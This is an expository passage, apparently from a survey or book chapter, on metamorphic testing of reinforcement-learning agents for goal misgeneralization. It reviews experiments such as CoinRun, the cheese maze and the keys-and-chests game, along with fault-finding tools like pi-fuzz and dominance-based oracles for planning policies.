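To test which goal a robot has learned, the tester also has to choose a decoy that shares some feature with the real target, such as a red ball next to a red apple. The extra objects that Valle and colleagues add are meant to be irrelevant, which suits a test of whether clutter disturbs the robot.

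In one of the environments that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, a dish is a natural decoy. The cheese sits on the dish in most training levels, so a mouse can learn to look for the dish. Moving only the dish gives a no-change relation on the end cell, provided the mouse can still reach the cheese. The relation shouldn't require the same route, because touching the dish ends the run and a correct mouse may have to walk round it.

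Some proxies are steps toward the goal, such as collecting keys to open chests. In another of their environments, the mouse earns reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Training levels mostly have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key in sight is nearly the right thing to do. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that values keys for themselves makes long detours for keys it can't use. An ordering relation should catch this, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't frame it that way. Adding 7 keys to a level with 3 keys and 3 chests can't make it harder, so a mouse that then takes longer to open the chests has broken the relation.

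### Declaring the wrong thing irrelevant

Suppose the tester has seen only levels with the cheese in the corner, wrongly assumes that the cheese's position doesn't matter, and writes a no-change relation under which moving the cheese shouldn't affect the end cell. The corner-seeker and the replayer pass, but the cheese-seeker, the only policy with the right goal, fails. If the developers then trained the agent until it passed, they would teach it the proxy.

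Research on image classifiers describes two corresponding errors. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, show that deep networks are too sensitive to changes irrelevant to the task and too insensitive to many relevant ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies insensitivity to small changes that alter the correct label but not the classifier's answer, and finds a trade-off between the two kinds of error. A no-change relation can detect only excess sensitivity, such as the yellow-seeker's reaction to the ball. The corner-seeker instead ignores a change that matters, and a mistaken no-change relation counts that as correct.

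Metamorphic testing therefore requires the tester to know the goal, though not the correct moves. Sometimes the designers haven't decided what the goal is. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. "Follow the line" and "follow the colour" are both possible relations, but only one can be valid, and the training levels don't determine which.

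### Finding out which goal it is

When the corner-seeker ignores the moved cheese, the tester learns that it isn't after cheese. It might be after the top-right corner, or after whichever corner is farthest from its starting point. Both goals lead to (4,4) if the agent starts at (0,0). If it starts at (4,0), the first leads to (4,4) and the second to (0,4). Langosco and colleagues found the same ambiguity in their coin game, where the agent could have been trying to move right or to reach the tall wall at the end. Their further experiments favoured the first explanation.

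Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In any one environment, many reward functions would make the observed behaviour the best available. Observing the agent in a second environment rules out any reward functions under which its behaviour there would not have been best, and further environments can rule out more. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) prove that if the experimenter can freely choose how actions lead from one state to another, a small number of environments is enough to identify the reward as fully as behaviour ever can.

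No experiment can remove all ambiguity about an agent's reward. Doubling all the rewards, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what the agent should do, so behaviour can't reveal the difference and it doesn't matter to a tester. An agent with the same reward everywhere is a harder case because every behaviour is equally good for it. It could act like a cheese-seeker in every test without preferring cheese. The proof also assumes that the agent always behaves optimally for its reward, which is a strong assumption for a trained network.

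The starting point also affects how soon an agent's actions show which of two goals it has. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) uses a measure called worst case distinctiveness, which is the largest number of opening moves that a best plan for one goal can share with a best plan for another. In one example, removing one permitted move from a grid forces the agent to turn left or right at once, so an observer can tell its goal from its first action.

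In the five-by-five grid with the cheese at (0,4), an agent starting from (0,0) can reach the cheese by moving four squares up the left-hand edge, and an observer still can't tell whether it was heading for the cheese or for the far corner. If it starts at (2,4), halfway along the top row, the cheese is to the left and the corner is to the right, so the first move shows which one it is heading for. No shortest route from there to the corner passes through the cheese.

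## Experiments that moved or changed the target

Researchers studying goal misgeneralization have often moved or replaced an agent's target to see what the agent does. They didn't call this metamorphic testing, so the relations given here are inferences from what they did. The table lists six comparisons by Langosco and colleagues, all using games adapted from Procgen, a collection that generates new levels automatically. The agents usually trained on 100,000 levels.

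| Source case | Follow-up case | Implied relation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end of the level | Coin elsewhere within reach | The agent goes to the coin | It generally ran on to the end |
| Cheese in the top-right corner of a maze | Cheese in a random place | The agent goes to the cheese | It went to the corner |
| Yellow line in a maze | Red line and yellow gem | The agent goes to the red line, if the designers meant "line" | It went to the gem 89% of the time |
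| Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | The agent stops collecting keys once it has enough | It collected every key before opening the last chest |
| Coin in view | No coin in view | The estimate of future reward falls | The coin made no discernible difference |
| Solid wall at the end of the level | Wall that the agent can pass through | The agent still stops at the wall, if the wall was its goal | It went through 114 times out of 114 |

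### The coin and the wall

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level full of enemies and obstacles, and only the coin earns reward. Langosco and colleagues measured how often the agent died or got stuck in the training environment, which they called capability failure. They then placed the coin randomly and measured how often the agent missed it but reached the end, which they called goal misgeneralization. A strict metamorphic test would instead run the agent twice on the same level, with only the coin moved. The tester could then exclude any level the agent couldn't finish in the first place.

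Even when every training level had the coin at the end, the trained agent missed the coin less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated for an agent that couldn't see it. This suggests that the coin influenced the agent somewhat, and that saying the agent "ignores the coin" is slightly too strong.

They then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. A few distinguishing levels were enough to teach the agent most of the difference between the coin and the end of the level.

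The 2% figure doesn't carry over to other tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% in their three grid environments. With ordinary training, goal misgeneralization persisted until the share reached about 10% when the proxy goal was the corner or the keys, and about 1% when it was the dish. So designers still need to test an agent even if they know its training included some distinguishing levels.

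As the previous section noted, the agent might have been running right or heading for the tall wall where the coin usually stood. Langosco and colleagues separated these two proxies by making the wall passable. An agent heading for the wall should still stop there, while an agent running right should carry on. The agent carried on every time it reached the wall. This is strong evidence that the wall was not its goal, but it doesn't prove that the goal was to run right, since an agent heading for the far edge of the map would have done the same.

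The comparison with and without a coin in view tests a different part of the agent, the critic. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and its estimates guide the learning of the actor, which chooses the actions. If the critic had learned that coins are the source of reward, its estimate should be lower when there is no coin. Langosco and colleagues checked this on 950 images from various stages of the game. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, whether or not a coin was there.

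The critic and the actor had different proxies. In a typical run where the agent could pass through the wall, the critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just short of the wall, but the actor then went straight through. A tester who relied on the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall and wrongly predicted that it would stop there. Where possible, metamorphic relations should therefore be about the agent's behavior rather than its value estimates.

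### Cheese that the agent finds only sometimes

In the maze game, Langosco and colleagues reported that an agent trained with the cheese in the top-right corner ignored the cheese when it was elsewhere. They also trained agents with the cheese anywhere within a larger region around that corner. Agents trained with larger regions found randomly placed cheese more often, but they still used its usual location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

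Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked more closely at one of these agents, which had trained with the cheese in the top-right five-by-five squares. They ran it in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the route to it branched off from the route to the corner, so the agent had to choose between them. Because the mazes have no loops, the agent couldn't come across the cheese on its way to the corner.

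The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs. In the others it often went to the corner, though in some mazes it reached neither. Agents trained with the cheese always in the corner square, or always in the top-right two-by-two region, didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right five-by-five region.

Whether the agent went for the cheese depended largely on distance, and it was more likely to do so when the cheese was close. Mini and colleagues predicted its choice from the straight-line distances between the cheese and the corner and between the cheese and the fork, and from the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". An agent that wanted only the cheese would take the fork towards it at any distance.

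The straight-line distance from the fork helped to predict the choice even after Mini and colleagues allowed for the number of steps, although it has no bearing on how long the walk takes. They suggest that seeing cheese nearby sets off the pursuit. (They are more confident that the number of steps affects the agent's decision than that the straight-line distance does.)

A metamorphic test that moves the target only once can therefore be badly misleading. If the tester puts the cheese near the fork, the agent will probably pass, but if the cheese is far away, the agent might go to the corner instead. Reporting only the overall pass rate would also hide this pattern. It would be better to keep the walls and the starting point fixed and put the cheese in every possible square.

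Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a set of their own agents on 122 levels that differed only in the position of the cheese. They coloured each square of the maze according to how well the agent did with the cheese there. Agents that had seen more distinguishing levels in training, or had trained with more advanced methods, succeeded with the cheese in more of the squares. The maps show where an agent's behaviour changes as well as how often it fails.

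### Collecting things that are no longer useful

The keys-and-chests game changes the value of the keys while leaving the target in place. Nearly every key is worth having when there are plenty of chests, but half of them are worthless when there are plenty of keys.

Langosco and colleagues' agent went out of its way to collect all the keys. The game displays the keys the agent already holds in the top-right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the run trying to reach them instead of opening the remaining chests.

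Total reward can be a poor way to detect this fault. At the discount factor Langosco and colleagues used, 0.999, an agent that wastes 20 steps on useless keys and then opens every chest loses only about 2% of the value of those chests. The fault is easier to see in the agent's route, because an agent that already holds as many keys as there are unopened chests gains nothing by making a detour for another.

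The relation has to be that specific because a tester who only counted keys would raise false alarms in two cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that picking up several keys before opening a chest can be right if the short delay makes later chests quicker to open. In some levels, all the keys also happen to lie on the best route through the chests.

Shah and colleagues describe a similar case in a small grid game. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, each of which destroys a monster on contact. One agent trained on runs of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, and then played for 200 steps. In the longer runs it often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless, but it kept collecting them and so got fewer apples. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on runs of 100 or 200 steps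 collected shields no faster than an agent moving at random.

The implied relation is that the agent should stop seeking shields when the monsters are removed. Shah and colleagues place the agent somewhere between always preferring shields to apples and preferring them only when there are monsters. It might therefore have satisfied a relation that required only some drop in shield-collecting. The tester needs to know how large the drop should be, and in this case the agents with longer training runs provided a standard.

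### Colour, shape and the random seed

In the experiment with the gem and the red line, Langosco and colleagues excluded runs in which the agent had to cross the line to reach the gem. The 89% comes from the remaining 102 runs. A later study found a flaw in the follow-up cases, which had seemed to show a clear preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent, so the agent doesn't see the maze as a human does. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased line-shaped objects about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time. In many of the original runs, then, the agent went to the gem when it couldn't see the line. As with the scrambled question about the capital of Chile, the transformation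 changed something the tester hadn't meant to change. Testers should inspect the follow-up case in the form the agent receives.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the experiment, with 5×5 mazes, no dead ends, and objects in pure colours that stayed the same when the image was shrunk. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one about 96, so they could easily tell whether an agent had kept its skill. The first agent they trained preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment.

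They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the training levels. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels. As a baseline, they found that an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching one object first in 80% of runs as a full preference.

When the agents could choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference and solved mazes just as well. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and most still solved mazes well. Some of these agents would pass a test of the relation "the agent should go to the line" and others would fail, although they had all learned the same task by the same method.

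Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that the agent's choice depends on which colour channel it learned to use, rather than on shape or colour as people understand them. The image reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red grid or the green one. In the green grid, a green line looks exactly like the old yellow line, so an agent that relies on that grid goes to it. On a black background, a green line is invisible in the red grid, so an agent that relies on the red grid goes to the gem. Nothing in training favours one grid over the other, and which one an agent uses seems to depend on the seed.

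The evidence for this is good but incomplete. On black backgrounds, an agent's choice between a green line and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line, which was less than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected. They also trained 100 agents to reach a red line, which appears in only one grid. Given a yellow line and a red gem, these agents split roughly evenly between the two. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected them to behave alike and say they can't explain the result.

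They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which an agent can find in any of the three grids, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Some agents behaved unlike any other in the group. Only one of the 512 was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The study covered more than 1,000 agents and 10 million runs.

These results limit how far a tester can generalize from a metamorphic test. A pass is evidence about one trained network, so developers who retrain it with a new seed need to test it again. If a training method produces a strange goal once in 500 runs, testing a handful of agents will almost certainly miss it.

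### Choices between many objects

Brown and Young extended this kind of test from a few pairs of objects to every pair in a large set. Their training objects came in three colours and four shapes, and they trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then trained eight copies of each agent further, one copy on each of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, and their first analysis covered these 108. Another 190 agents had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze during at least one stage, bringing the total to 298.

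For the tests, Brown and Young added one new colour and two new shapes. The resulting 24 objects make 276 pairs. Each agent ran 100 mazes per pair, or 27,600 runs, and the whole group completed more than 8 million.

The agents tended to follow shape more than colour. Crosses attracted them most, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, attracted them least. Langosco and colleagues found that agents followed colour more than shape in their gem experiment, even though both teams trained image-processing networks to solve mazes. A tester therefore can't assume that agents will usually follow colour, or usually shape, and should vary both.

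Earlier training also affected which objects agents were drawn to. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross was still drawn to blue things and to diamonds. Another agent, trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross, was much less attracted to crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross, and its attraction to red grew stronger. It could apparently do well at the second task largely by following the colour it had learned in the first. This suggests that testers should include the targets of earlier training stages among their decoys, though Brown and Young don't discuss such tests.

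Each of the 298 agents had a different training history and only one random seed, so given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, any single agent's behaviour could be partly due to luck. The averages over many agents are more reliable, but they come from one network design and one training algorithm.

### Transitivity as a relation over three cases

None of this would matter much if the agents chose haphazardly, so Brown and Young checked whether the agents' choices were consistent with each other. The simplest such check is a metamorphic relation over three cases. Suppose an agent reaches a cross more often than a ring when both are present, and a ring more often than a diamond. If its choices are transitive, it should also reach the cross more often than the diamond. The tester can check this without knowing which object the agent ought to prefer.

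Brown and Young tested a stronger condition. They gave each object a score and assumed that the difference between two scores determines how often the agent picks one over the other:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here s_A and s_B are the scores of objects A and B. It follows that the odds multiply along a chain:

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

For example, if an agent picks the cross over the ring 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. If it picks the ring over the diamond 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. The model then predicts odds of 12 to 1 for the cross over the diamond, or about 92%. Any rate above 50% would satisfy plain transitivity.

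Averaged over all 298 agents, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Brown and Young left out pairs in which the agent's rates for the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

Some of the remaining errors are probably noise. With 100 runs per pair, an agent with no preference would show a gap of 10 points or more in over a third of tests, and no score could predict its direction. The agents may therefore have been somewhat more consistent than the figure suggests.

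One set of three objects is a very weak test of transitivity. Three pairs have eight possible patterns of winners, and six of them are transitive, so an agent whose preferences were set by coin tosses would pass three times out of four. The relation becomes useful over many sets. Twenty-four objects make 2,024 sets of three, and the coin-toss agent would break transitivity in about 500 of them.

Small violations can also arise by chance. One of the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan. But all the rates were between 45% and 50%, and they thought the cycle was almost certainly a statistical artefact. A tester should count a violation only when all three preferences are clear.

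Passing the transitivity relation shows that an agent's choices are coherent, but not that it has the intended goal. Any fixed ranking of the objects will pass, including the reverse of the intended one. One agent trained to reach a yellow line preferred a green line to a red line, and a red line to a yellow gem. That ranking is transitive, but a designer who had meant "go to yellow things" would want the gem at the top. To detect a wrong goal, the tester needs a relation that specifies which object the agent should prefer.

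Checking for transitivity is more useful alongside a test that moves or alters the target. That test can show that the agent isn't pursuing the intended goal, and consistent choices among other objects make it more likely that the agent is competently pursuing something else. Clear cycles in its choices would count against that explanation.

A score for each object describes only an average over many mazes. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied went for nearby cheese and tended to neglect distant cheese. An agent like that could have transitive preferences on average, even if its choice in any one maze depended on which object was closer. A tester could check for this by repeating the three comparisons with both objects at equal distances, then with each object nearer in turn.

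## Making the task easier and checking that the agent does no worse

In the experiments that moved the coin or the cheese, the agent could still reach the target, so missing it was clearly a mistake. Failures of driving and robot agents are often harder to judge. A car may crash because its policy steered badly or because traffic left it no way out, and a walking robot may start too far off balance for any movement to keep it upright. Treating every crash as a fault would blame the agent for crashes it couldn't have prevented. An ordering relation avoids this by comparing the agent's results in two situations, one of which is known to be no harder than the other.

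### Avoidable and unavoidable failures

Earlier work on testing agents mostly searched for situations that ended in failure, on the assumption that a well-designed agent could always avoid it. Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, count a situation as a fault only if some other policy would do better there. In the notation used earlier, policy π has a fault at state s if

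P(π, s) > P*(s)

that is, if π fails more often from s than the best policy would. Checking this directly requires knowing the best policy, which testers seldom do.

Eniser and colleagues avoid this problem with the relaxations described earlier. Under their exact definition, the policy must succeed from the easier state t with every random seed for which it succeeds from the harder state s. A random seed is a number that fixes every chance event in a simulator.

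The earlier proof shows that if an agent fails more often from t than from s, some of its failures from t were avoidable. For example, if it fails 10% of the time from s and 30% from t, at least 20 of the 30 percentage points were avoidable.

The comparison is valid only when the task is made easier, because any agent may fail more often when the task gets harder. *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025), a doctoral thesis by the lead author of the 2022 study, states this rule backwards in its introduction but correctly in the formal proof.

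### How π-fuzz searches for faults

Eniser and colleagues built a tool, π-fuzz, that makes these comparisons automatically. It needs the trained network and a simulator that can start from any chosen state. The search has five steps:

1. π-fuzz puts one random starting state of the game into a pool of test states.
2. It takes a random walk of a few steps, 80% of the time from a state in the pool and otherwise from a new starting state. In about one walk in five, it draws the actions from the agent's own policy instead of choosing them uniformly at random.
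3. It adds the state where the walk ended to the pool, but only if that state is different enough from every state already there. Each state is a list of numbers, and the tool measures the straight-line distance between the lists.
4. Once the pool is complete, it goes through the states and makes up to 500 altered versions of each, with a single change that makes the task harder or easier.
5. It runs the agent from the original and altered states, and reports a fault if the agent did worse in the easier one.

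The researchers designed the changes by hand for three games.

| Game | Task | Change that makes it easier | Change that makes it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Drive to the end of a two-lane road without a collision | Remove a car ahead | Add a car at a safe distance |
| LunarLander | Land a spacecraft on its legs | Lower the ground | Raise the ground |
| BipedalWalker | Walk a two-legged robot over rough ground | Make the ground smoother | Make the ground rougher |

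The changes have to be small. An agent that copes well with a situation is unlikely to fail in a much easier one, and an agent that fails is unlikely to succeed in a much harder one, so comparing the two situations would probably reveal nothing. For the same reason, π-fuzz never applies two changes in a row.

Drawing some actions from the agent's policy helps most in LunarLander, where random engine firings soon put the craft in a state it can't recover from. It raised the average number of faults found from 22.5 to 59.1. The diversity filter lowers the count. Without it, π-fuzz found 336.2 faults in LunarLander, but they were more alike. The filter is also slow. In Enişer's later measurements for LunarLander, finding a different enough state took 82 seconds on average, compared with 4 milliseconds to add any state. In *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, Eisenhut, Schuler and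 colleagues (2024) study ways to steer the random walks towards states where the policy does badly.

### Fixing the random seed

Highway and LunarLander both involve chance, so π-fuzz has to run the agent many times from one state to estimate how often it fails. Eniser and colleagues used 50 runs. (With up to 500 noisy comparisons per state, some apparent faults could be due to chance, a problem the next section takes up.)

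A faster check uses the same seed for both runs. If the agent fails from the easier state but succeeds from the harder one, it has a seed-specific fault, meaning that another policy would have succeeded given the same chance events. In Enişer's measurements for Highway, this check took 0.4 seconds per state, compared with 10.1 seconds for estimating failure rates.

A seed-specific fault isn't always a real one. Suppose a car stays in the right-hand lane, and once in a thousand runs another car pulls in and hits it. With that seed, changing lanes would have prevented the crash, but staying in the lane may still be the best policy overall. This seldom mattered in LunarLander, where 98% of the seed-specific faults that the basic check reported were also faults when judged by estimated failure rates.

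*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also makes its tests repeatable by defining a test case as a state and a key that determines all the simulator's randomness. It then marks each run as a pass or fail, which is simpler to apply but doesn't separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones.

### How many of the faults the method found

Highway is simple enough for a program to work out the best achievable result from each state, so Eniser and colleagues could compare their method with a perfect oracle. They also tried a rule-based check, which assumed that an action that worked in the harder situation should be kept in the easier one. The table gives the average number of faults over eight 24-hour runs, along with results from a repeat of the experiment in Enişer's thesis. For the rule-based check, it counts only reports that were real faults.

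| Check | 2022 study | 2025 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxations, estimated failure rates | 553.2 | 631.6 |
| Perfect oracle, failure rates | 588.7 | 650.1 |
| Relaxations, one fixed seed | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| Perfect oracle, one fixed seed | 79.8 | 82.0 |
| Rule-based check, one fixed seed | 40.3 | 38.5 |

In the 2022 study, the relaxations found 94% as many faults as the perfect oracle when the tool estimated failure rates, and 89% as many with a fixed seed. The fixed-seed counts are much lower because that check skips every state from which the agent happened to succeed with the chosen seed. The rule-based check found only about half as many faults as the perfect oracle, because an agent can take the same first action in both situations and go wrong later.

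The agents were well trained. The driver averaged 21 points in a game where the best possible score was about 30. Hundreds of avoidable failures in such an agent are good evidence that measuring average reward can leave many faults undetected. But the perfect oracle was available only for the simplest game, so we can't assume that relaxations do as well elsewhere.

In LunarLander, Eniser and colleagues searched for a way to save the craft, starting from the test states where the agent went on to crash. They found that at least half of the crashes were unavoidable, so a tester who counted every crash as a bug would have been wrong about at least half of them.

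The totals can also overstate how many different mistakes an agent makes. One version of the fixed-seed check takes states where the agent succeeds, makes them easier and looks for failures. In Enişer's thesis, this version found about 16,000 further faults in Highway and 17,000 in LunarLander. Since it makes hundreds of variants of each state, many of these faults are probably the same mistake repeated.

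Enişer also tried to repair the agents by starting some training runs from states where π-fuzz had found faults. The driver then had fewer faults without losing reward. The lander improved only if the developers accepted about 3% less reward, and the walker didn't improve.

### When "easier" is doubtful

The proof depends on the easier state being a relaxation. This is clearly true in Highway, where the other cars never change lane or speed. A series of moves that avoids all of them also avoids the ones that remain after the tester removes one.

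It is less clear that lowering the ground in LunarLander makes the task easier. Enişer argues that the same decisions that avoid a crash on the higher ground would avoid one on the lower ground. But a lander that repeated the same engine firings would fall further at the end and could hit the ground too fast. The relation is still plausible, because the definition requires only that some policy succeeds, and a lander with extra height can usually brake again. It might fail for a lander that is already tipping over, which could settle on its legs if the ground were close but roll over if it had further to fall.

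Another result in the thesis adds to this concern. In 5,000 tests, Enişer raised the ground and had a trained agent play ten games on both the original and the raised ground, using the same ten seeds. On average, the agent won more games on the raised ground in about 3,330 of the tests. When the tests lowered the ground instead, the agent won fewer games on the lowered ground in only about 125. The agent may have failed avoidably in most of the states, which came from a π-fuzz pool. But the result would also fit if higher ground sometimes makes the game easier.

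Gross and colleagues used the method on Cart Pole, a game in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. They made the task easier by reducing the angle between the pole and the vertical, and found over 100 faults. Here too the relation has exceptions when the pole is moving. A pole that leans left and is swinging slowly to the right may come to rest upright on its own, whereas an upright pole swinging right at the same speed will fall unless the cart catches it.

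### Deriving the relations automatically

*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) removed the need to design relaxations by hand. The paper deals with classical planning problems, where nothing is random, every action has a cost, and a formal model lists the possible actions and the goal. An agent has a fault at a state if it fails to reach the goal from there when some plan would, or reaches it at a higher cost than necessary.

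Let h(s) be the cost of the cheapest plan from state s, and c(s) the cost of the agent's own plan, which is infinite if the agent never reaches the goal. A dominance function D gives a guaranteed minimum for how much cheaper t is than s:

D(s, t) ≤ h(s) − h(t)

A program can compute D from the formal model without solving the problem. It splits the description of a state into small groups of variables, works out a value for each group and adds the values up. If the agent reaches the goal from s, and D gives a finite value for the pair, then t is a fault whenever

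c(s) − c(t) < D(s, t)

For example, suppose D(s, t) = 3 and the agent's plan from s has cost 10. An optimal plan from s then has cost at most 10, so an optimal plan from t has cost at most 7. If the agent's plan from t has cost 9, that is at least 2 more than necessary. An ordinary ordering relation would not catch this, because it only requires the agent to do no worse from the easier state.

D can also be negative, in which case t may be the harder state. Suppose the tester makes s by removing an obstacle from t, and getting round that obstacle adds 2 to the cost. Then D(s, t) = −2. If the agent's cost from s is 10, a cost of 12 is enough from t. An agent with a cost of 13 from t has a fault, while one with a cost of 12 may or may not have one.

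Eisenhut and colleagues used dominance functions in two ways. In the simpler one, they changed a single variable in the test state and compared the agent's costs before and after. They limited this to ten altered states per test because the networks were slow to run.

The other method, bound maintenance, keeps an upper bound u on the cheapest cost from every state seen so far, and passes improvements from state to state:

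u(t) ← min(u(t), u(s) − D(s, t))

Suppose the agent's runs from states A, B and C cost 10, 7 and 9, with D(A, B) = 3 and D(B, C) = −1. The run from A sets the bound u(A) = 10, which gives u(B) = 7 and then u(C) = 8. The agent's run from C cost 9, which is above the bound, so C is a fault. If a search later finds a plan from A that costs 8, the bounds fall to 8 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C, so A and B are faults too. Any state from which the agent's route passed through A is also a fault, because the agent could have switched to the cheaper plan at A.

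The table compares the two methods with a search that tries to improve the agent's plan, or to find one if the agent found none. The combined method starts with bound maintenance, then searches if necessary and uses the search results to update the bounds. Each figure is the share of test states that the method showed to be faults.

| Problem | One changed variable | Bounds alone | Bounds with a short search | Plan search | Combined |
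|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 11.0% | 32.9% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Satellite | 42.7% | 52.7% | 53.1% | 54.5% | 58.1% |
| Transport | 25.0% | 27.5% | 29.3% | 35.3% | 35.4% |
| Storage | 10.8% | 3.8% | 25.5% | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| Floortile | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 5.0% |

Some of the test states contained no fault, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean a poor test. But plan search found at least as many faults as either purely metamorphic method on all five problems, and many more on Storage. On a sixth problem, Blocks, an even simpler search did best. It tried every sequence of up to two actions, letting the agent take over after each one, and found faults in 59.7% of the states, against 34.7% for the combined method.

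Bound maintenance was usually faster than plan search, which needed more than half an hour to overtake it in Transport and Blocks, among others. The combined method was the most reliable overall, which suggests that metamorphic relations are more useful alongside search than as a replacement for it. Eisenhut and colleagues note that the method goes beyond metamorphic testing once the bounds come from search as well as from the agent's own runs.

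### Catching a wrong goal by removing a wall

Neither group of researchers discusses wrong goals, so applying their methods to goals is an inference. The tester needs a way to recognize success at the intended goal, and the definition of success matters a great deal.

In the three games that Eniser and colleagues used, a run fails only if the agent crashes. A lander that had learned to hover forever would never fail, so it would pass every comparison. For the mouse in the maze, a suitable definition of failure is not eating the cheese within 20 moves.

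This example uses the same five-by-five grid, with (0,0) at the bottom left and (4,4) at the top right, and a mouse that has learned to go to the top-right corner. The mouse now starts at (0,4), the top-left corner. A wall fills the middle column except for a gap at the bottom, at (2,0). The cheese is in the gap, and eating it doesn't end the run this time. To make the task easier, the tester removes the top piece of the wall, at (2,4).

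| Level | Cheese-seeker | Corner-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Only gap at (2,0), with the cheese in it | Eats the cheese after 6 moves | Eats the cheese after 6 moves, on its way to the corner |
| Second gap at (2,4) | Eats the cheese after 6 moves | Walks 4 moves along the top row to the corner and misses the cheese |

Removing a wall can't make the cheese harder to reach, because every earlier route stays open. The corner-seeker reaches the cheese with the wall in place but misses it once the wall is gone, so its failure was avoidable. The tester detects this failure without moving the cheese or working out the right route. Removing a wall usually doesn't change whether a level is distinguishing, but it did here because the wall had forced the mouse past the cheese.

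The verdict shows only that the failure was avoidable, so the tester still has to look at where the agent went, which in this case was straight to the corner.

### How an agent with the wrong goal escapes

Now suppose there is no wall in the middle column, the cheese is at (0,0), directly below the mouse's starting point, and a block at (0,2) is between them. A cheese-seeker goes round the block and reaches the cheese in 6 moves. The tester removes the block, which cuts the distance to 4 moves. The corner-seeker walks along the top row to (4,4) both times. It fails in both levels with probability 1, so it does no worse in the easier level and passes the test.

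As with the repainted floor earlier, both levels are distinguishing, but the agent goes wrong in the same way in both. An agent that always fails can never break an ordering relation, so the tester needs evidence that the task could have been done to catch it.

Another level where the agent succeeds can provide such evidence. If nothing in the game is random, the definition used by Eniser and colleagues makes any two solvable levels relaxations of each other. The tester can therefore compare a level with the cheese at (4,4), where the corner-seeker succeeds, with the level where the cheese is at (0,0). The tester has to know that the mouse can reach the cheese in the second level, which is easy to check in a maze. This is the moved-target test from the previous section, with a proof that the failure was avoidable.

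The advice to make only small changes may also be wrong when testing for wrong goals. It assumes that an agent fails less as the task gets easier, which is reasonable for a driver who lacks skill. But a mouse that seeks the corner misses any cheese off its path, however close. If it can walk eight squares to cheese in the corner but ignores cheese two squares away, lack of skill is a poor explanation. Failure after a change that makes the task much easier can therefore be better evidence of a wrong goal than failure after a small change, provided the new level isn't so strange that it confuses the agent.

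Random walks are also limiting because they reach only states that the agent's actions can produce from an ordinary starting state. A mouse can't move the cheese by walking, so if the cheese is in the corner in every starting state, it will be there in every state in the pool unless one of the tester's changes moves it. Eisenhut and colleagues' single-variable changes avoid this limitation because they can produce unreachable states, but their method requires a formal model of the problem, which most simulators don't provide.

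Evidence that success was possible can also come from search or from another agent. In the level with the cheese at (0,0), even a simple search would find the four-move route. Counting moves can also expose an agent that reaches the intended goal only after a detour for something else, such as the mouse that collects useless keys. In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann propose oracles that compare policies on planning problems. For reinforcement learning, *Learning from the Test* (2026) presents a tool, Delta, which trains a second agent, the challenger, on data recorded during safety tests of the first. If the challenger earns more reward than the original agent, Delta reports a fault.

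A challenger could expose the corner-seeker even where the corner-seeker always fails, but only if the challenger has learned to go to the cheese. It learns from recorded runs instead of exploring. If those runs come from a mouse that always heads for the corner, they may contain few or no examples of reward for eating cheese elsewhere, and the challenger could easily learn the same proxy.

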